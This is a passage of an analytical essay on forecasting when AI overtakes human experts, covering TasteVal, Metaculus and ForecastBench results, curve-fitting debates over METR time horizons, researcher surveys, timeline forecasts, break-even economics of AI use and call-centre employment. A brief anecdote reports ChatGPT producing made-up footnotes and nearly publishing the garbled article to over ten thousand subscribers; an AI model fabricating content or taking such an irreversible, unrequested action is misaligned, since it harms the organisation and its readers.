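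Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. Its average run cost $282, including computing time, while the average human run cost $9,123. The multiplier's 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied enormously between tasks. In calculating it, Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between the AI's runs, but not for the chance that a different two or three experts would have done better or worse. Claude Fable 5.1, with a multiplier of 1.68, was not clearly ahead of the experts.

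The baseline is harder to beat than the median expert because it uses the best expert result on each task. The best of two randomly chosen experts is above the median 75% of the time, and the best of three 87.5% of the time. A different expert could set the baseline on each of the eight tasks, so no single person had to match it on all of them. The AI's result, by contrast, is an average over six runs per task. Passing this baseline therefore implies passing the median expert, provided the experts were at least as good as the field as a whole, which seems likely given where they had worked.

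### How much of research does TasteVal cover?

Unlike most real research problems, each task came with a quick, reliable score that showed whether the last experiment had helped. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks and retested two older models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had the advantage of still seeing the score. But if Opus 5.5 also lost about half of its multiplier, it would be roughly level with the best expert instead of well ahead.

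Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely than the strongest human researchers to mistake a chance result for a real improvement. Those researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

The objection about originality is less convincing. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the human submissions. Of the experts' work, 72% combined known methods in a new way. The test may not have needed original ideas, in which case it can't show whether the models or the experts are better at producing them.

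TasteVal also does not cover the choice of problem, which many researchers would say matters most. An AI that needs half the computing time to answer a question is not much use if the question wasn't worth asking. TasteVal supports a claim about how AI compares with the median expert at designing experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen and can easily score.

Its results also show how much a trend can depend on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 90 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 100. A model that finishes at 90 has a multiplier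 of 0.5, and one that finishes at 100 has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% higher score doubles the multiplier. In any single run, though, an AI that is ahead of the expert on one measure is also ahead on the other.

### Professional forecasters

Metaculus is a website where people and AI programs, known as bots, estimate the chances of future events. It has regularly compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. Metaculus has generally required its professionals to rank in about the top 2% of its forecasters, so they are far better than the median forecaster on the site. Pooling ten people's forecasts makes them even harder to beat.

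Metaculus compares forecasters with a logarithmic score. If the professionals gave a probability of *p* to what actually happened and the bots gave it *q*, the professionals' lead on that question is

100 × ln(p / q)

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 70%. If the event happens, the first gains 25 points on the second. If it doesn't, the first loses 110 points to the second, having given the actual outcome only a 10% chance while the second gave it 30%. An overconfident forecaster will therefore fall behind, even if the events they call likely usually happen. If the true chance is 70%, the first forecaster loses about 15 points per question on average.

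In spring 2025, professional forecasters led the bots by 20 points per question, equivalent to giving 61% to what happened when the bots gave 50%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. That lead is equivalent to giving 50.13% instead of 50%.

A tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. If the lead typically varied by 50 points from one question to the next, a hundred questions would leave a margin of error of about ten points, and the bots could still be quite far behind. The similar result in spring 2026 makes that less likely. By a strict standard, AI was clearly behind in spring 2025 and isn't yet clearly ahead, so the crossover with this team still has no end date. The speed of the change fits Margondai and colleagues' finding that AI in other fields has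 repeatedly gone from well below the experts to level or better in one or two years.

The bots probably forecast better than the median professional, because they tied with a team of ten, and a team of that size usually forecasts better than its typical member. But the bots also worked as a team, so the tie doesn't show how well a single bot would do.

The Metaculus Cup is useful here because it is open to both people and machines and ranks entrants individually. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. No AI had won before. The two systems beat every person who entered, including any professionals among them, and finished far above the median entrant.

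A single win can overstate a bot's skill. When many bots enter a contest, the top-scoring bot will have been lucky as well as good. Metaculus also adds up points across questions and over the time each question is open, which rewards forecasters who answer every question and update often. A bot can reread the news on every question each morning, while a person with a job may skip half the questions. This helps a client who wants up-to-date forecasts on a hundred subjects, but it doesn't show that the bot would forecast any one of them better than the person would.

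### What forecasting contests get right

Of the four fields, forecasting gives the best evidence about when AI catches up with people, partly because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. If one season's questions are unusually hard, everyone's scores fall, but the gap between people and bots is still informative. Persuasion is harder to compare because every conversation is with a different person. Hackenburg and colleagues' canvassers might have done better with the people who talked to the AI, and only a large sample and random assignment can rule that out.

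Events also determine how good a forecast was, whereas SDBench needs a judge to decide whether a diagnosis is close enough and GDPval needs graders to choose between two reports. It therefore matters less who runs a forecasting contest. Donations and TasteVal's scores are objective too, but the answer to a forecasting question doesn't exist yet when people and bots respond, so a model can't have seen it in training. Jaffe and Sherburn have to keep their tasks secret to get the same protection, which makes the tasks hard for outsiders to check.

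The biggest difference is that Metaculus's professionals forecast again in each contest, which keeps the human baseline up to date. Jaffe and Sherburn can test new models on TasteVal, but unless they recruit more people, they will be comparing them with the same 24 experts, who did the tasks once. Without the earlier rounds, Metaculus's summer result would show that the two teams were close, but not that the bots had closed a 20-point gap. Repeating the contests also makes it easier to spot a lucky result.

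The method works only for questions whose answers become known fairly soon. A four-month contest can't test forecasts about the next twenty years, and skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term forecasting. The results are also harder to interpret if the professionals start to rely on AI.

Medicine could adopt much of this design, because a patient's diagnosis often becomes clear later. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Doctors will assess the same patients independently, and researchers will compare the results. Microsoft hasn't given a start date. If the researchers also recorded each patient's eventual diagnosis and included specialists as well as generalists, the study could show whether AI has passed the median doctor who would treat these patients.

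## How well can the date of a crossover be forecast?

The crossovers described so far became clear only after they happened. Firms and governments that want to prepare for a crossover need to estimate its date in advance. The simplest way is to extend the trend in AI scores until it reaches the human score.

### A straight-line projection and its errors

Suppose the leading AI scores *a* today and gains *b* points a year, so its score after *t* years is *a* + *bt*. If the human score *h* doesn't change, the crossover comes when *a* + *bt* = *h*, or

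t = (h − a) / b

An AI that scores 68 and gains 6 points a year will therefore match the median accountant's 80 in two years.

An error in the human score moves the date by the size of the error divided by *b*. The highest score on the ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 7-point error in a human baseline moves the crossover by six months. At 6 points a year, the pace for non-reasoning models, the same error would move it by 14 months. Fast progress therefore makes the date less sensitive to the definition of an expert. The two expert averages for GPQA Diamond are 11.5 points apart, but OpenAI announced a score above the higher one only three months after announcing a score above the lower one.

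An error in the pace matters more when the crossover is further away. Suppose AI really gains 10.5 points a year instead of 14. If it is 28 points behind, it needs two years and eight months to catch up instead of two years, and if it is 7 points behind, it needs eight months instead of six. Testing more people is therefore the best way to improve the forecast of a close crossover, while the forecast of a distant one depends more on the pace.

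Experts' scores can rise too, especially if they start using AI. If AI gains *b* points a year and experts gain *c*, the gap shrinks by *b* − *c* points a year. With AI gaining 14 points a year and experts gaining 4, a 28-point gap takes 2.8 years to close.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

A percentage can't follow a rising straight line for long, because it can't go above 100%. In the MIT study, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half went from 60% to about 70% in 1.25 years. A straight line through those points gains 8 percentage points a year and reaches 90% after another 2.5 years. A logistic curve instead adds a fixed amount each year to the natural logarithm of the odds. That figure went from 0.405 to 0.847, a gain of 0.353 a year, and it is 2.197 at a 90% success rate. The curve therefore takes

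(2.197 − 0.847) / 0.353 ≈ 3.8 years

| Success rate to reach | Years on a straight line | Years on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 99% | 3.6 | 10.6 |

The choice hardly matters for a threshold just above today's score, but at 99% it changes the date by seven years.

When AI's score is near the bottom of the scale, a straight-line forecast puts the crossover too late. If AI goes from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line takes eight more years to reach 20%, while a logistic curve takes two and a half. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he didn't fully appreciate this when he made some of his forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94%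 by September 2026.

### Is exponential growth about to level off?

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, so forecasters disagree about how long its exponential growth can last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, to METR's data on 15 leading models. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth has been slowing since then. It also fits the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

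That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose the curve with the smallest errors in the time horizon, measured in minutes, so the early models hardly count because their horizons were so short. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

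Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the next model released had already proved the forecast wrong. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after the forecast's steepest point with a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so the forecast's ceiling was probably no higher than about four and a half hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about twelve hours.

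Alexander accepts that all exponential growth ends, but argues that forecasters often expect the end too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power.

His reply is less effective against Ge and colleagues' second model, which treats a language model's basic ability and its reasoning as separate technologies. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the model multiplies the two. Growth can then look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the previous one slows. The curve for reasoning is steepest in June 2026, and the model's projections stay close to METR's until July. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, but they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

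Early data can't settle the question, because a sigmoid starts out almost exactly like an exponential. If *K* is the ceiling, *r* the growth rate and *t₀* the steepest point, then

sigmoid = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

exponential = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the sigmoid by the exponential gives 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of its ceiling that the sigmoid has reached. At a tenth of its ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential. METR's estimates for recent models are far too uncertain to reveal a difference that small. Even at its steepest point, the sigmoid is only one doubling behind the exponential.

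Alexander suggests applying Lindy's Law to trends that nobody understands well. Under this rule, a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a chance of *s* / (*T* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. If the AI trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026 and had a 22% chance of ending within two years. But if we count from the first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend is a little over two years old and the chance is nearly 50%. The rule doesn't determine which start date to use, though Ge and colleagues' second model supports the later one.

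Judging by METR's November update and Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score, progress hasn't levelled off so far. The dispute matters most for distant thresholds, since METR's exponential and the two-technology model would have given nearly the same date for a crossover before July 2026.

### A projection that came true early

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

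In October 2025, superforecasters had a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that the best AI score was improving by about 0.016 a year. Dividing the 0.020 gap by that rate gives parity 1.25 years after GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, in about May 2026. Bastani and colleagues instead extended a line fitted to several leading models and got November 2026. The dates differ because GPT-4.5 was about half a year ahead of that line when it came out.

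| Questions | Projected date of parity | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from data series, such as inflation | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Drawn from prediction markets and similar sites | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | An AI system first ranked above superforecasters in July 2026 |
| Both together | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | Parity likely by July 2026 |

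The combined date is later than both of the others, probably because different models led on each type of question, and one system had to do well on both to match the superforecasters overall.

The July result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The combined forecast was four months late, which is good for a straight-line projection, but its interval was so wide that it included almost any date in 2026 or 2027. The top system, from Cassi AI, also searched for current information and combined several models, whereas the earlier models used in the projection had simple prompts and no access to news.

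It is less clear whether parity had arrived. The test only found no significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences between the question sets. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Its forecasters normally work in teams, which do better. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute also acknowledges that the old baseline is a weakness, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

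AI may also owe some of its success to other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows models the current market price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, so they may be level on market questions partly because both are close to the market. Wilson also found people and AI almost level on Metaculus, which has an up-to-date human baseline.

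The straight line did better than most people's judgement. In a survey from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many who expected an early win thought it would mean little. One of them said that with so many systems taking the test, a system would eventually pass by chance.

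### What AI researchers predict

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks when machines will outperform people at every task, and when they could do so in every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone shouldn't come later than the first. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the pooled forecasts in the 2023 survey reached a 50% probability in 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164, so the forecast for occupations moved 48 years closer between the two surveys.

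Forecasts also depend on how the survey asks for a date. Half the researchers gave the number of years until a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave its chance of happening within a set number of years. For all tasks, Adamczewski reports a median answer of 20 years in the first group. In the second, the median chance was only 30% after 20 years and reached 50% after 40. When he combined both milestones and both ways of asking, the median forecast was a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the researchers' forecasts for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%, so a single median date doesn't show how much they disagreed.

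Narrower milestones are easier to check. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. By 2023, the 352 researchers surveyed had been too early on six and too late on six. They had predicted that AI would write the essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. ChatGPT met five of them three months after the survey ended, although the researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. AI had already reached some of the others before the survey, but the researchers still predicted they were years away.

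Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In the six years between the surveys, the median predicted date moved back by three years. If researchers tend to say "about six years" for any moderately hard problem, their forecasts will look accurate when the problem takes six years and inaccurate when it takes three months. Much of the good result from 2016 may therefore be luck.

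It also left the distant predictions untested. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026.

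### How forecasters did on 2025

One-year forecasts have been much better, at least for benchmarks. Epoch AI checked predictions for 2025 by 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its posts on X. Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
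|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecaster correctly predicted a crossover on RE-Bench during the year. A score of 1 on that benchmark matches the human experts who set its baseline. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, where AI gained 47 points in a year, so a 20-point error amounts to being about five months late.

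The revenue forecast had a similar error in time, although it looks far worse. Epoch AI later put the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion, so revenue grew 4.8-fold during the year. At that rate it would have passed $16 billion in about seven months, five months earlier than forecast. Forecasters can be wrong by a factor of two about the level and still be only a few months wrong about when AI reaches it. However, five months is a large error for a forecast of only twelve months.

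Todd's review of more recent forecasts found that most people still expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took six to 18. He chose which forecasts to review, so this isn't a full record, but he includes several of his own failures. One reason he gives for them is that he set his predictions halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and progress has continued at the faster rate.

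### Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach milestones well above the median expert. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI as AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

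The group's dates have moved a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its best-known work, described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* also reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

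These forecasts relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In terms of the basic formula, *h* is missing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore preferred to measure how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extended the trend in the speed-up minus 1. If *U* is today's speed-up, *U\** is the one that an Automated Coder would bring and *D* is the doubling time, then

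t = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for Automated Coder. Together they give a date of about May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Time to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 months |
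| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Today's speed-up is only 1.2 | 33 months |

The definition of the milestone matters least here. The biggest change comes from today's speed-up, which researchers could measure but haven't yet measured well.

In November, new evidence about the pace of progress brought the dates forward again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, in 2027. They also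 give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. An advance that takes a year at twice the old pace would take 18 months at 1.3 times and eight months at three times. If AI's help with research keeps growing, *b* will rise over time, so a straight line will give a date that is too late.

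The size of the revision is a reason to treat the new dates with caution. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November, they considered AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, so both findings can be right, but the forecast depends so heavily on one new estimate that it could easily change again.

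### How to write a better forecasting question

Questions about thresholds often end in disputes over whether AI has reached them. The 421 forecasters had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question had no answer. Alexander and his fellow judges decided that an AI system had become good enough in 2019 to win the World Series of Poker, while researchers in 2022 predicted that this would happen in 2027. Automated Coder may be even harder to judge, because it depends on a choice that a company may never have to make. Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that forecasting sites keep frustrating people by gaming the rules for settling questions.

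Some vague predictions can be made testable. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate that prediction precisely enough to be proved true or false. Redwood Research also wishes Anthropic had predicted some earlier steps, so that outsiders could check progress before the final date.

A question about a curve is easier to settle, though not always simple. The RE-Bench result for 2025 came from one model's scores on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have done better. Interpreting the score is harder. RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, so Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't show that AI can automate research. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly without knowing whether a company will need fewer researchers.

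A question can avoid both problems by asking for the gap between AI and a particular group of people. One example is "On 1 March 2029, by how many points will the best AI costing under $50 per tax return beat or trail the median score of 100 practising accountants?" A gap of zero marks the crossover, so the answer has a clear meaning. Because the answer is a number, a dispute over one badly marked tax return might change it by a fraction of a point instead of turning a yes into a no.

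Forecasters should give a range as well as a best guess. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to be 4 points behind, with an 80% chance of being between 12 points behind and 4 points ahead. If the distribution is bell-shaped, that forecast gives AI about a 26% chance of being ahead.

The question should also specify who will run the test, the minimum number of tasks, and what happens if the test closes. The accountants need to take the same new test as the AI, because using a group last tested years earlier would cause the same arguments as ForecastBench's superforecasters. Asking forecasters when the gap will reach zero also helps. If a forecaster gives an even chance that it will do so by the end of 2029, but only a 20% chance that AI will be ahead then, they can correct the contradiction before anyone relies on either answer.

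## When does a crossover matter outside the test?

The date of a crossover is worth forecasting only if people act differently once it arrives. Most clients want acceptable work for less money or in less time, and don't care whether AI ranks above the median accountant. AI may meet that need long before it passes the median expert, or still not meet it long afterwards.

### What success rate makes AI worth using?

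Suppose a task costs $100 to do by hand. An attempt by AI costs $2, and a person's time to check it costs $30. If the checker catches every failure and someone redoes it by hand, AI saves money when

2 + 30 + 100(1 − p) < 100

where *p* is the AI's success rate. This is true when *p* is above 32%. An AI that gets only 40% of the tasks right would still save $8 on each one.

Now suppose the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $5,000, perhaps in fines. The average failure then costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $5,000, or $590. AI saves money only if

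32 + 590(1 − p) < 100

which requires a success rate above about 88%. In general, AI has to succeed at a rate of more than

1 − (H − A − C) / F

where *H* is the cost by hand, *A* the cost of the AI, *C* the cost of checking and *F* the average cost of a failure.

| Situation | Success rate AI needs |
|---|---|
| The checker catches every failure | 32% |
| The checker misses one failure in twenty | 80% |
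| The checker misses one failure in ten | 88% |
| The checker misses one failure in ten, but the AI is free | 88% |
| Nobody checks | 98% |

These sums leave out human mistakes. When those are included, AI can outperform the median expert and still not be worth using. Suppose the median accountant gets 80% of tax returns completely right, and the mistakes in each of the others cost the client $50. A return then costs $110 on average. An AI that gets 85% right outperforms the median accountant, but if one in ten of its failures goes unnoticed and costs $5,000, it costs the client about $122 a return.

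The answer also depends on who pays for the mistakes. In the main example, if the AI's developer covered the $5,000 losses, the client would save money at any success rate above about 24%. But at a 24% success rate, the losses would average about $380 per task, so no developer would cover them for $2.

The price of AI matters most when it is high. SemiAnalysis, a research company, notes in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) that many tasks can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. If an attempt cost $60 instead of $2, the AI would need a success rate of 98%. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. After one year at that pace, the $60 attempt would cost less than $5 and the required success rate would be 89%. A second year would lower the required rate by less than a percentage point. By then, the firm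 using the AI would gain much more from a checker who missed fewer mistakes.

### An attempt to automate one job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) tries to explain why AI's economic effects "remain muted" as of February 2026, even though AI matched professionals on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark within months of its release. According to the essay, researchers need benchmark tasks that they can grade quickly and often, so they choose tidy ones, while real work is messy.

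GDPval is an awkward example because grading by human experts is slow. The essay also appeared at most five months after the crossover, and few firms reorganise their work that fast. The missing economic effects could therefore mean that GDPval is a poor guide to real work, or that firms hadn't yet responded.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, sought more direct evidence by trying to automate three tasks from his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and asked whether he would use the result.

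| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's date for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from data he supplied | So many small errors that he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with made-up footnotes | Mid-2028 |

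He gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026. The article still failed after he gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds. Under the break-even formula, a lower price for the AI wouldn't have helped, because checking and correcting the work took more effort than doing it by hand.

The copying task needs the least expertise, and Ho usually does it in about two hours. But at one point ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. Publishing it would have embarrassed the whole organisation, while a bad draft wastes an hour of an editor's time. An AI could therefore be reliable enough to draft articles long before anyone should let it publish them.

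This was one person's judgement of his own work, and he chose the tasks because he expected them to be hard for AI. The larger test that Hong and colleagues ran at Epoch in October is better evidence, and no model passed it either. They suggest that AI's economic effects have been muted because someone still has to find and fix the remaining mistakes. They say staff will hand over a task when AI meets all the requirements, as happened with simple charts. That is the right threshold for work that nobody reviews, but a firm can save money much earlier if mistakes are cheap to find and fix.

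When AI can do all three tasks, Ho expects to keep his job and spend his time on whatever AI still does badly, which he calls a shift in the bottleneck. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for a podcast, for example, they would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. He warns that people who reduce a job to one task, and then predict when AI will do that task, will usually expect automation too early.

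If AI takes over the tasks that fill 60% of a worker's week, the remaining tasks still take as long as before, so the worker can produce at most 2.5 times as much. Whether the employer then needs fewer workers depends on how much more of the work its customers want to buy.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that no capability threshold will have sudden effects on society. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could miss the explosion, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they argue, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

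Their main reason is that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments had to adapt their laws. As AI makes some tasks cheap, workers also move to tasks that it can't yet do, so the work that counts as economically valuable keeps changing.

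Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves a given task, from power, which is what people allow it to do in the world. In their example, even a brilliant AI can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. A laboratory test therefore can't show whether the AI outperforms people at the job.

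That argument is strong for medicine but much weaker for jobs such as writing advertisements, which a firm can hand to AI without asking anyone. The comparison with electricity is also limited, because factories needed new wiring and machinery to use it, while many offices can use AI on the computers they already have.

Critics can also reply that technology has displaced workers quickly before when it was both cheaper and good enough. When a telephone company switched a city to mechanical dialling, it no longer needed most of that city's operators, although converting the whole United States took decades. Individual farms also replaced horses quickly, though the change was slow across the country. More recently, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut hundreds of offshore contractor jobs after introducing AI, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

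The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that a whole economy takes years to adjust, but a telephone operator whose city was about to convert had very little time. They also accept that some effects might be sudden if AI could improve itself without limit, and they want early warning of that. They don't think a definition of AGI would provide this warning, since AI could meet the definition without being close to improving itself.

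### What has happened to call centres?

If crossovers displace workers quickly, call centres are a likely place to see it. The work is speech and text, and a company can send a customer to a chatbot as easily as to a person.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and the latest fall was the steepest. There were no year-on-year falls in the previous 62 quarters, which go back to the start of 2009. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots were spreading.

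The workforce data company also compared employment in call centres with employment in other office work in middle-income countries. The two moved together until ChatGPT came out. Since then, call centre employment has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. Other changes that mainly affect call centres, such as better self-service websites, could still explain part of the difference.

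A fall of 5.3% in two and a half years is about 2% a year, far slower than the decline in a city's telephone operators. But this figure understates the change, because employment had been growing. If employment would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it is now about 10% below where it would have been. Companies also plan deeper cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

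By contrast, employment has grown in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. This category is broader than call centres, and the figures come from the industry's own association.

Employment can fall globally but rise in the Philippines if work moves there from richer countries, and AI may be helping it to move. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that AI might similarly be increasing trade in labour by making language less of a barrier.

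AI can also make each worker more productive. The Straits Times describes a 2025 study in which customer support workers resolved 15% more issues an hour with AI. At that rate, a firm with the same number of issues needs 13% fewer hours, but a firm whose issues increase by more than 15% needs more hours than before. Growth in the Philippines therefore doesn't rule out that AI has displaced workers there.

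A fall in employment does not show that AI is the cause, either. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years. The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, though he had an interest in reassuring clients.

*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that job growth in outsourcing is slowing in the Philippines too, although revenue is still rising. The industry's best case for 2028 is now 2.14 million jobs, down from a target of 2.5 million. But the old target may simply have been too optimistic, since it required growth of 9.6% a year. The new figure requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% achieved in 2025.

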